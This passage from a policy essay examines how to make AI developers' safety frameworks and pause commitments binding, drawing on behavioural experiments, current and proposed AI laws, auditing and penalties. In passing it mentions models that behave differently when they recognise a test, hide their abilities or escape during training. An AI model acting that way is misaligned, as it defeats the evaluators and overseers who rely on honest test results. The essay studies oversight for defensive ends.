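Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could run its cleaning equipment just for the day. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test creates a similar problem, which changing who pays the tester would not solve. A voluntary safety framework also lacks a regulator that can penalise developers, as Gujarat's could by cutting off a plant's electricity. Without such a penalty, a developer might receive a more accurate test result and release the model anyway.

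### Known and unknown thresholds

Some dangers depend on what several parties do together. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied this by having 400 students in Germany play a game for real money in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips for the group. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. For every chip that anyone gave, all ten members received 5 cents. Each student also had €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, but every member lost €15 if the group gave fewer than 150 chips. The students announced non-binding pledges before contributing.

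If everyone gave 15 chips, each student spent €6, received €7.50 and finished with €32.50. If nobody gave anything, each finished with €16. If the group was on track to give exactly enough, a student who held back one expensive chip would save €1 and lose more than €15, so once the students expected one another to contribute, nobody gained by cheating.

Other groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Holding back one chip now raised the chance of the €15 loss by one percentage point. A student who did so saved €1 but lost an expected 15 cents from the added risk, plus the 5 cents the chip would have earned them. The group still did best by giving all 200 chips, but each student did better by giving fewer.

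When the students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. Ten of those 20 groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten succeeded. When the threshold was uncertain, all 20 groups failed, and only four had given enough to have any chance of success. Students facing an uncertain threshold pledged slightly more on average, about 16 chips compared with about 15, but gave only about half as much as the others.

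To find out how much uncertainty it takes to break cooperation, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the range. If the threshold lies somewhere within a range of R chips, holding back one chip raises the chance of the loss by 1/R. A student whose group is giving just enough to be safe should therefore contribute the last chip only if

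15/R + 0.05 ≥ 1, which means that R must be no more than about 15.8.

Cooperation should then survive a range of 10 chips and collapse at 20. The table gives the results for 500 students, again in groups of ten.

| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
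| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 condition each had at least a 30 per cent chance of success. Every group failed when the range was 20 chips instead of ten, even though reducing it from 100 chips to 20 had made the students much more honest about their pledges.

Better information may also arrive after people have settled into bad habits. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people at an Australian university play a similar game in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and would lose 90 per cent of what remained if the group missed its threshold. Some groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain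 groups learned that it was between $108 and $132.

Those groups gave significantly more in the remaining rounds than groups that received no warning. Seven of the ten warned groups reached $120, the middle of the range, compared with three of the ten unwarned groups. With so few groups, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18). A vaguer warning, with a range of $84 to $156, made little difference. Even with the precise warning, only two groups gave the $132, or $22 per player, that would have made them safe. Hurlstone and colleagues note that an uncertain threshold is still better than none, because earlier experiments found that people contributed more when they knew that some threshold existed.

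For AI developers, the unknown threshold is the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous. A framework can state an exact pass mark, like Northfield's 60 per cent, without showing where the danger begins. The students with a known threshold cooperated because they were certain to lose money at 149 chips. A company in the grey zone that Holden Karnofsky described has no such certainty, so it can tell itself that one more release will probably be harmless. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest adding enforcement where nature provides no clear deterrent, citing the trade restrictions in the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A legal limit with a dependable penalty could provide a clear deterrent for AI, even if the limit were only a rough guide to the danger.

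Restraint could be easier or harder for AI companies than for the students in these games. The students played for about €30 and stayed anonymous, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's games they made only one contribution that counted. Developers see one another's releases year after year and have reputations to protect, which should help them cooperate. But every student suffered the full personal loss if the group failed, whereas most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. Students could also make up for others who contributed little, whereas if a single reckless release can cause a disaster, extra caution by other companies cannot prevent it.

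### How people interpret a narrow escape

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, studied what people learn when luck prevents a failure. Students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Only luck separated the near miss from the failure, but participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and quite differently after a failure.

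In further experiments, participants had to decide whether to keep operating a simulated Mars rover whose wheels might fail. Those who had read about earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often than the others. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Their choice may therefore not have come from reasonably treating survival as some evidence that the hazard was less dangerous than feared. A manager could put the right probability in a risk report and still act as if it were smaller.

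Near misses can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about threats such as hurricanes and a storm approaching an oil rig. People took more risk after a near miss if they interpreted it as a disaster that did not happen, but took more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

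This suggests that how a company describes an incident internally could affect its next decision. Anthropic left its biological weapons filters off for contractors' traffic for eleven months. If nobody misused the models in that time, staff could conclude either that the filters mattered less than they had thought or that the company had been lucky. Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for the period, so it did not simply count those months as a success.

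Managers may be able to encourage people to interpret near misses more cautiously. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, NASA kept better records of near misses and made better use of them when its leaders acted on what they said about safety and stressed the importance of its projects. This evidence is historical, so other changes at NASA may explain part of the pattern.

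Because NASA staff took part, the rating experiment is more relevant to AI companies than a study of students alone would be. But judging a stranger in a story is easier than judging one's own team before a launch. The experimenters also told participants about the near misses, and NASA's engineers could take a booster apart after a flight and measure the damage to its seals. An AI developer, however, may never find out that someone got past its filters and gave up one step short of a weapon. It would then have a clean record and feel safer without having to reinterpret a near miss.

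### Responsibility for an earlier decision

People also find it hard to abandon a course of action they chose themselves, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In 1976 Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive splitting research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose which division got a first investment of $10 million and then learned how it had turned out. Others took over after someone else had made that choice. All of them then had $20 million more to split. When the first investment had gone badly, students who had made it themselves gave the same division about $13 million on average, compared with about $9 million from students who had inherited the decision.

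The extra $4 million shows the effect of personal responsibility, but it doesn't prove that the students were wrong to continue, because a struggling division may need more research. A 2012 meta-analysis of later studies by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found that responsibility for the original decision increased escalation, as did money already spent. Combining the studies makes the estimate more precise but not more realistic, because many of them also used students in invented business cases.

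This result needs care when applied to AI, because Staw's students were deciding whether to rescue a failing project, whereas a model approaching a capability threshold is usually a technical success. The closer parallel is an earlier judgement that the model would be safe to build. An executive who approved the training run on that basis may be slow to accept evidence against it. The experiment therefore supports giving the release decision to someone who did not approve the training. At Anthropic, by contrast, the Responsible Scaling Officer who judged Opus 4.6 was also the company's chief scientist.

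None of these experiments took place inside an AI company, and there are too few frontier developers to assign half of them to a new rule and expect a clear result. Researchers could instead, for example, give several hundred qualified evaluators the same ambiguous test scores, tell a random half that the launch is a week away, and compare how many in each group let the model pass. This would measure the effect of a deadline fairly cleanly, but it would not reproduce the pressure on people whose shares, colleagues and reputations depend on the answer.

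## Proposals and laws for keeping triggers binding

In a voluntary framework, the developer controls the test, the decision and the wording of the promise. California, New York and the European Union now have laws covering the largest developers' safety frameworks. These laws give the promises some legal force, but the developers still write most of the terms.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act largely follows it. The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Stelling and colleagues explain that providers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets specified criteria.

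| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Yes | Yes | Full text to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes, for companies that sign the Code |
| Explain changes | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Same | Keep a change log with reasons |
| Notify authorities | Serious incidents within 15 days, and regular summaries of risk from internal use | Serious incidents within 72 hours | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, and a report on each new model |
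| Accept outside assessment | No, but the framework must describe how the company uses outside assessors | Same | Independent testing of models, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

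None of these laws sets a capability threshold of its own or orders a pause when a model reaches one. The European Code comes closest, because a company that signs it may proceed with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, but the company writes the criteria itself. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by barring developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

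The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so California's maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. The European maximum of 3 per cent is about 11 days' revenue, which could matter to a company deciding whether to delay a launch by a week or two.

### A duty to follow a text the company can rewrite

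Requiring a company to follow its own framework prevents little if the company can easily change it. Suppose N-5 fails Northfield's test on a Monday, the board relaxes the pass mark on Friday, and the company releases the model a week later. California would require Northfield to publish the new text and a justification, but the company could wait until about three weeks after the release. The law doesn't specify what justification is sufficient.

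A company can also keep its more demanding promises out of the framework that the law enforces. Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Mowshowitz describes this arrangement as one submission for the law and another "for real". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, criticised Anthropic for being the first company to create a weaker alternative. In a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reprinted, Calvin says the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company.

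Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the separate framework for flexibility. This argument has some merit, because if every ambitious promise exposed a company to fines, it might publish only promises it was certain to keep, and outsiders would lose the more informative document. But the separation also lets Anthropic change the Responsible Scaling Policy without changing the text that California enforces. OpenAI made the same separation when it designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the official framework.

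California's SB 53 partly covers voluntary policies, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. A company could therefore break the law by claiming to follow its voluntary policy while secretly ignoring it, but not by openly weakening the policy.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

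The federal government has so far relied on cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order requesting a month's access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft requested 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

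The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. According to BillTrack50, large developers would have to publish a framework and have an independent auditor check each year whether they follow it. For very large developers, licensed organisations would also continually assess whether the framework is good enough. FAI, a technology-policy think tank, points out that developers below the top tier would only need to be certified as following the framework they had chosen. A company could therefore pass its audit by following a very weak framework.

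The bill also allows the commerce secretary to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would need a written finding to do this but could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary finding, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

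The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revision that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. The revision would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

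Other bills would go further. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to act, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

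Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on the dispute over state laws. Democrats won both chambers in November, which improves the chances of a stricter bill. But Trump can still veto one, and he has dismissed the warnings of catastrophe as a hoax.

### Change logs, notice periods and open exceptions

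The easiest reform is a public log of every change to a framework and the reason for it, as Stelling and colleagues recommend. Anthropic's log revealed a dropped promise about ASL-4 tests that the company's web page had left out. But OpenAI's list of key changes didn't mention that it had weakened its promise on audits, so a marked-up comparison of the full texts is safer than a summary. Even a perfect log records only changes in wording, so it would not have revealed that Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for contractors.

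A notice period would make late changes less useful. Kydland and Prescott's two years would be too long for AI, but a much shorter period could work if it were longer than the delay the company wanted to avoid. N-5's safeguards will take another two months. With 30 days' notice, Northfield could loosen its policy and still release the model a month early. With 90 days' notice, the safeguards would be ready before the looser policy took effect, so Northfield would gain nothing by loosening it.

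Under a 90-day notice rule, Anthropic would have had to announce its narrower ASL-3 security standard by 21 February 2025 to use it for the release of Claude Opus 4. It announced the change eight days before the release. A notice period would also delay the correction of a bad test, so it should apply only to changes that lower a requirement, and stricter rules should take effect immediately. Companies would sometimes dispute which kind of change they were making. For example, Anthropic's revised threshold for new biological weapons became stricter in some respects and looser in others.

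A framework needs an exception for real emergencies, which the company must invoke in public. METR's original proposal and OpenAI's 2025 framework both include one, and the Swiss debt brake's escape clause shows that this can work. However, GovAI warns that an exception based on marginal risk gives a company under pressure a reason to argue that its model adds little risk, even when that is untrue. An outside evaluator could check the argument, but companies would still breach the framework rather than invoke the exception if they expected no one to notice.

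### Auditors and embedded evaluators

The Gujarat experiment, in which false passes fell by about 80 per cent, is unusually strong evidence that companies should not choose or directly pay the auditors who inspect them. A similar scheme for AI might collect a fee from every large developer and let a public body assign the testers.

Licensing testers, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, would not achieve the same independence if developers could still choose among them, because a tester hoping for repeat business would have a reason to be lenient. Apparently to address this problem, the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the licensed organisations remain independent of the industry.

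There may also be too few qualified testers to assign at random. Anthropic argued in its 2026 policy that broader outside review was not yet feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. GovAI replies that Anthropic could help create them, for instance by promising to work with them. Such a promise would give new organisations a reason to hire and train people, though Anthropic would still choose its own tester for the time being.

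An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei proposed this in September, Anthropic committed to it, and OpenAI promised to match the commitment. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervision. The evaluator could discover a skipped test, a private waiver or four failed runs before the one that passed. In the stop-or-continue model, embedding raises *d*, the chance that others notice a breach.

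Banking also shows the limits of the idea. JPMorgan's regulator had dozens of examiners inside the bank while the London losses grew, and regulators were slow to act on examiners' early criticism of the banks that failed after 2008. Evaluators therefore need enough time and expertise to examine the right things, and someone has to act on what they find.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz calls the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI excellent, but says that evaluators have turned out to get less access than employees because the companies also have trade secrets to protect. One compromise would be to let evaluators see everything but publish only their conclusions and whether any secret evidence affected those conclusions. The public would then have to trust the evaluators, which is still better than having to trust the company.

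### A regulator that can say no

In his November essay, Amodei proposed requiring testing by a government agency or a licensed third party and giving regulators the power to block a release. Mathur explains that this power would also cover training and internal use, and that companies would have to assess the risks before starting either. This would catch dangers that a release gate misses, such as a research model that escapes during training.

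Amodei also wants the law to prevent a company from training or deploying a model that passes a capability threshold without matching safety improvements. According to Diario TI, a qualified agency would set the thresholds, and the essay suggests no specific numbers for them. Amodei argues that voluntary promises are not enough because one careless company could endanger the public even if the others behaved well. A legal threshold would also remove the complaint that careful companies lose ground to careless ones, at least among companies subject to the same law.

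The effect of these laws would depend heavily on who has to prove what. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary must find a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". The nuclear regulator hesitated to shut down Davis-Besse because its staff wanted firmer evidence of danger than its rules required. An AI regulator that had to prove imminent catastrophe would probably hesitate even more, since a model has no visible warning sign like the rust on the reactor's lid. Drug companies, by contrast, must show that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it. Applying that standard to AI would put the burden of proof on the company but also delay many harmless models.

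Anthropic's own lobbying shows how easily a bill's details could undermine the principle. The company shared a draft bill with Congress, and the text leaked. Calvin said the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law while setting "an enormously high bar" for the government to block a model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. In the November essay, he wrote instead that federal law should mainly set a minimum standard that states may exceed.

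A regulator can also decline to use its powers. The president can fire the commerce secretary, and a president who sees AI mainly as a contest with China may not want any American model suspended. Congress could reduce this problem by making some responses automatic, as it did for banks with very little capital, but the bank rules worked poorly because the measurements of capital came too late.

### A waiting period between models

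Amodei's proposed limit on recursive self-improvement is closer to a stock-market circuit breaker. After finishing a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it in research on future frontier models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) notes that the responsible agency could extend the wait. The wait would apply even if nobody had found the model dangerous, so staff would have less reason to argue over an ambiguous test, though they could still dispute whether a model was "much more capable".

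The wait would slow development by less than its full length, because researchers could go on using the previous model. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days delays the next generation by

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

If the new model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would delay its successor by 45 days, and Anthropic's current 14-day trial would delay it by 7. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the delay from a 90-day wait would be 81 days. The limit therefore has more effect as AI takes over more of the research, which is when people would most need time to examine a new model. This assumes that the developer stops using the model for such work, and that inspectors can tell capability research from safety research.

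Some critics think any such limit is too weak. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Casar argues that slowing down is not enough and that AI too powerful for humans to control should be illegal. A waiting period gives researchers time to discover a problem, but the company can continue when the period ends even if the problem remains unsolved. Preventing that would also require a power to block the company from continuing.

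### Promises that depend on rivals

A company could promise to pause on condition that its main rivals make the same promise. In the Northfield example, this could produce a pause that neither company would accept alone. International treaties often work this way. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took effect only after at least 11 parties, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the main harmful chemicals, had ratified it.

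Under its current policy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the costs are similar. GovAI welcomes this because it could encourage companies to compete on safety. A joint pause is much harder to arrange, since one refusal can release everyone from the agreement. The companies would probably need a way to check one another's compliance. They would probably also need a government's permission, because agreeing among themselves to hold back products may break competition law.

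### Penalties fixed in advance

A developer could deposit money with an independent trustee and lose it if an outside evaluator found a breach. This would set the penalty in advance, so nobody would have to decide on one after a breach, when a new model might already have many users. Halac and Yared's work supports a clear penalty that applies even to small breaches, although their model concerns governments and deficits.

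The penalty needed depends on how likely a breach is to be discovered. In the stop-or-continue model, Northfield loses 100 if it pauses and bears 20 of the expected harm if it continues. If outsiders notice a breach 30 per cent of the time, the total penalty must be at least 267 to make Northfield stop. If they notice 90 per cent of the time, 89 is enough. Better inspection therefore allows smaller penalties, which are easier to impose. EU ministers have repeatedly avoided imposing large budget fines, which suggests that this matters.

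A penalty that is too small can increase violations. In an experiment published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini introduced a modest fine for parents who collected their children late from six Israeli day-care centres. Late collections roughly doubled, apparently because parents saw the fine as the price of extra care. A developer might likewise treat a $1 million fine as the cost of an early launch and feel less obliged to keep its word. Civil liability avoids a fixed price because a court can match damages to the harm. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for failing to take reasonable care, even when they comply with AI regulations. But after a catastrophe, a company might be unable to pay the damages.

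### Rehearsals and smaller stops

Companies could also practise pausing. A rehearsal might stop a training run for a day without warning, or require a team to withdraw a model from internal use within an hour. The company would learn who has the authority to act, which systems fail when a model is withdrawn, and how much the interruption costs. Without practice, pause procedures can fall into neglect, as the American draft did. American stock exchanges already require major trading firms to take part in yearly tests of the circuit breakers.

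A rehearsal tests whether a company can stop, but not whether its leaders would choose to if a rival were about to launch. It may also become a formality that staff schedule for when they are least busy. OpenAI gave its safety drills lower priority in 2025, which suggests that even a company that sees their value may not keep running them unless somebody checks.

With graduated responses, a developer would lose less each time it decided to stop. It could cut off a model's internet access after a first warning, end internal use after a second, and stop training after a third. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms works on this principle. Stock-market halts and the wind limit for Challenger's launch suggest that people are more likely to obey a limit when they lose little by doing so.

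Small measures can also become a way to avoid the large one, as they did when the Army managed without a draft. Each step should therefore lead automatically to the next if the danger remains after a fixed time. Gradual steps can be too slow, as they were for the banks that failed after 2008, so the company or regulator should be able to skip straight to a full stop after the most dangerous findings.

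### Goals and reports instead of a pause

GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund argue that replacing the promise to pause can be better than strengthening it. They considered three options Anthropic had when it rewrote its policy. It could have kept the promise and paused, at the risk of falling behind. It could have kept the promise but used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to understate its marginal risk. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why, and adopted public goals and risk reports, which is what it did. They prefer the third option, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

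Their argument makes a good point about incentives. If reporting a danger triggers an expensive stop, staff have a reason not to find one. If it leads only to a report, they can be more honest, and the public may learn about the danger earlier. Anthropic's candid risk reports are some evidence for this. But honesty about a danger is useful mainly if somebody then reduces it, and Anthropic's policy required no action when the company's own estimate of one risk rose in August 2026. Mowshowitz also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

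Several results would support the alternative. The company would report missed goals as prominently as successes and keep difficult goals in place after missing them. Outside reviewers with access to the full evidence would usually agree with its estimates. Most importantly, when a report showed a higher risk, the company would change its plans in ways that set back its other work, perhaps by delaying a product or moving staff. Anthropic delayed pre-training and moved more than 100 people to safety work, which is an encouraging example. A single example can't show that the goals and reports caused the change, especially since Amodei attributes the delay to a general decision to meet a higher standard.

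If the company met nearly all its goals while outside reviewers found its overall risk rising, that would count against the approach, because the goals would then be too easy or aimed at the wrong problems. Williams and Freund suggest adding firmer commitments that would burden the company relatively little, such as a minimum budget for the safety goals or board approval before the release of very capable models. Outsiders could check whether the company had kept them, but such commitments wouldn't replace a pause in an emergency.

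### A weak clause redrafted

Suppose Northfield had published this promise, which uses the kind of language found in many real frameworks.

> If tests suggest that a model could give significant help with biological weapons, we may consider delaying its release, as appropriate, taking account of industry conditions. We may update this policy from time to time.

The following version combines several of the proposals.

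> 1. An evaluator assigned by a public body and paid from a common fund will test each new model and each significant update with the tools customers will have. The evaluator will publish every result.
> 2. A model passes if it answers no more than 106 of the 200 questions correctly. A missing result counts as a failure.
> 3. If a model fails, we will not release it until its safeguards have withstood a month of attack by testers the evaluator chooses. If this takes more than 90 days, we will also stop training the model.
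> 4. The board may allow one limited release of 30 days if the evaluator confirms that a rival offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. We will first publish the evaluator's findings and the board's reasons.
> 5. A change that lowers any requirement takes effect 90 days after we publish it with our reasons.
> 6. If the evaluator finds a breach, a trustee will give our deposit to a public fund.
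> 7. We will rehearse a halt twice a year, on dates the evaluator chooses.

Lowering the pass mark to 106 correct answers resolves the ambiguous score. N-5 answered 116 questions correctly, so it fails. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a score of 106 ends just below the old limit of 60 per cent. A model with a true score of 60 per cent would pass only about 3 per cent of the time, but one with a true score of 50 per cent would fail about 18 per cent of the time. The public would lose some useful releases, at least temporarily, in exchange for fewer dangerous ones.

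| Way around the promise | What now prevents it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the test | A missing result is a failure | Calling an update insignificant |
| Read an ambiguous result as a pass | A fixed mark with a margin for error | A model that hides its ability |
| Redefine the threshold | 90 days' notice | A change made well before a model is ready |
| Grant a waiver | One public exception, with outside confirmation | A limited release while a rival is careless |
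| Substitute other measures | A specified month of attack by independent testers | Testers who miss a serious weakness |
| Amend or delete the promise | 90 days' notice and published reasons | Dropping it before the next model |

The new terms also raise the expected cost to Northfield of quietly breaking its promise. Suppose the deposit raises the total penalty from 150 to 250, and the evaluator raises the chance of discovery from 30 to 90 per cent. The expected cost of a quiet breach would then be 20 + 0.9 × 250 = 245, compared with 65 before. Northfield would accept a two-month pause, which costs about 100, but would still be tempted to break its promise if the pause lasted six months and cost 260.

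Northfield could adopt the pass mark, the notice period and the rehearsals now, and set up the deposit by contract. It couldn't create the public body or make its rivals pay into a common fund, and without a law its board could cancel the whole arrangement with 90 days' notice. The clause also doesn't address dangers that the 200 questions don't cover. Similarly, Challenger's launch constraint applied to one joint, but the leak occurred in another.
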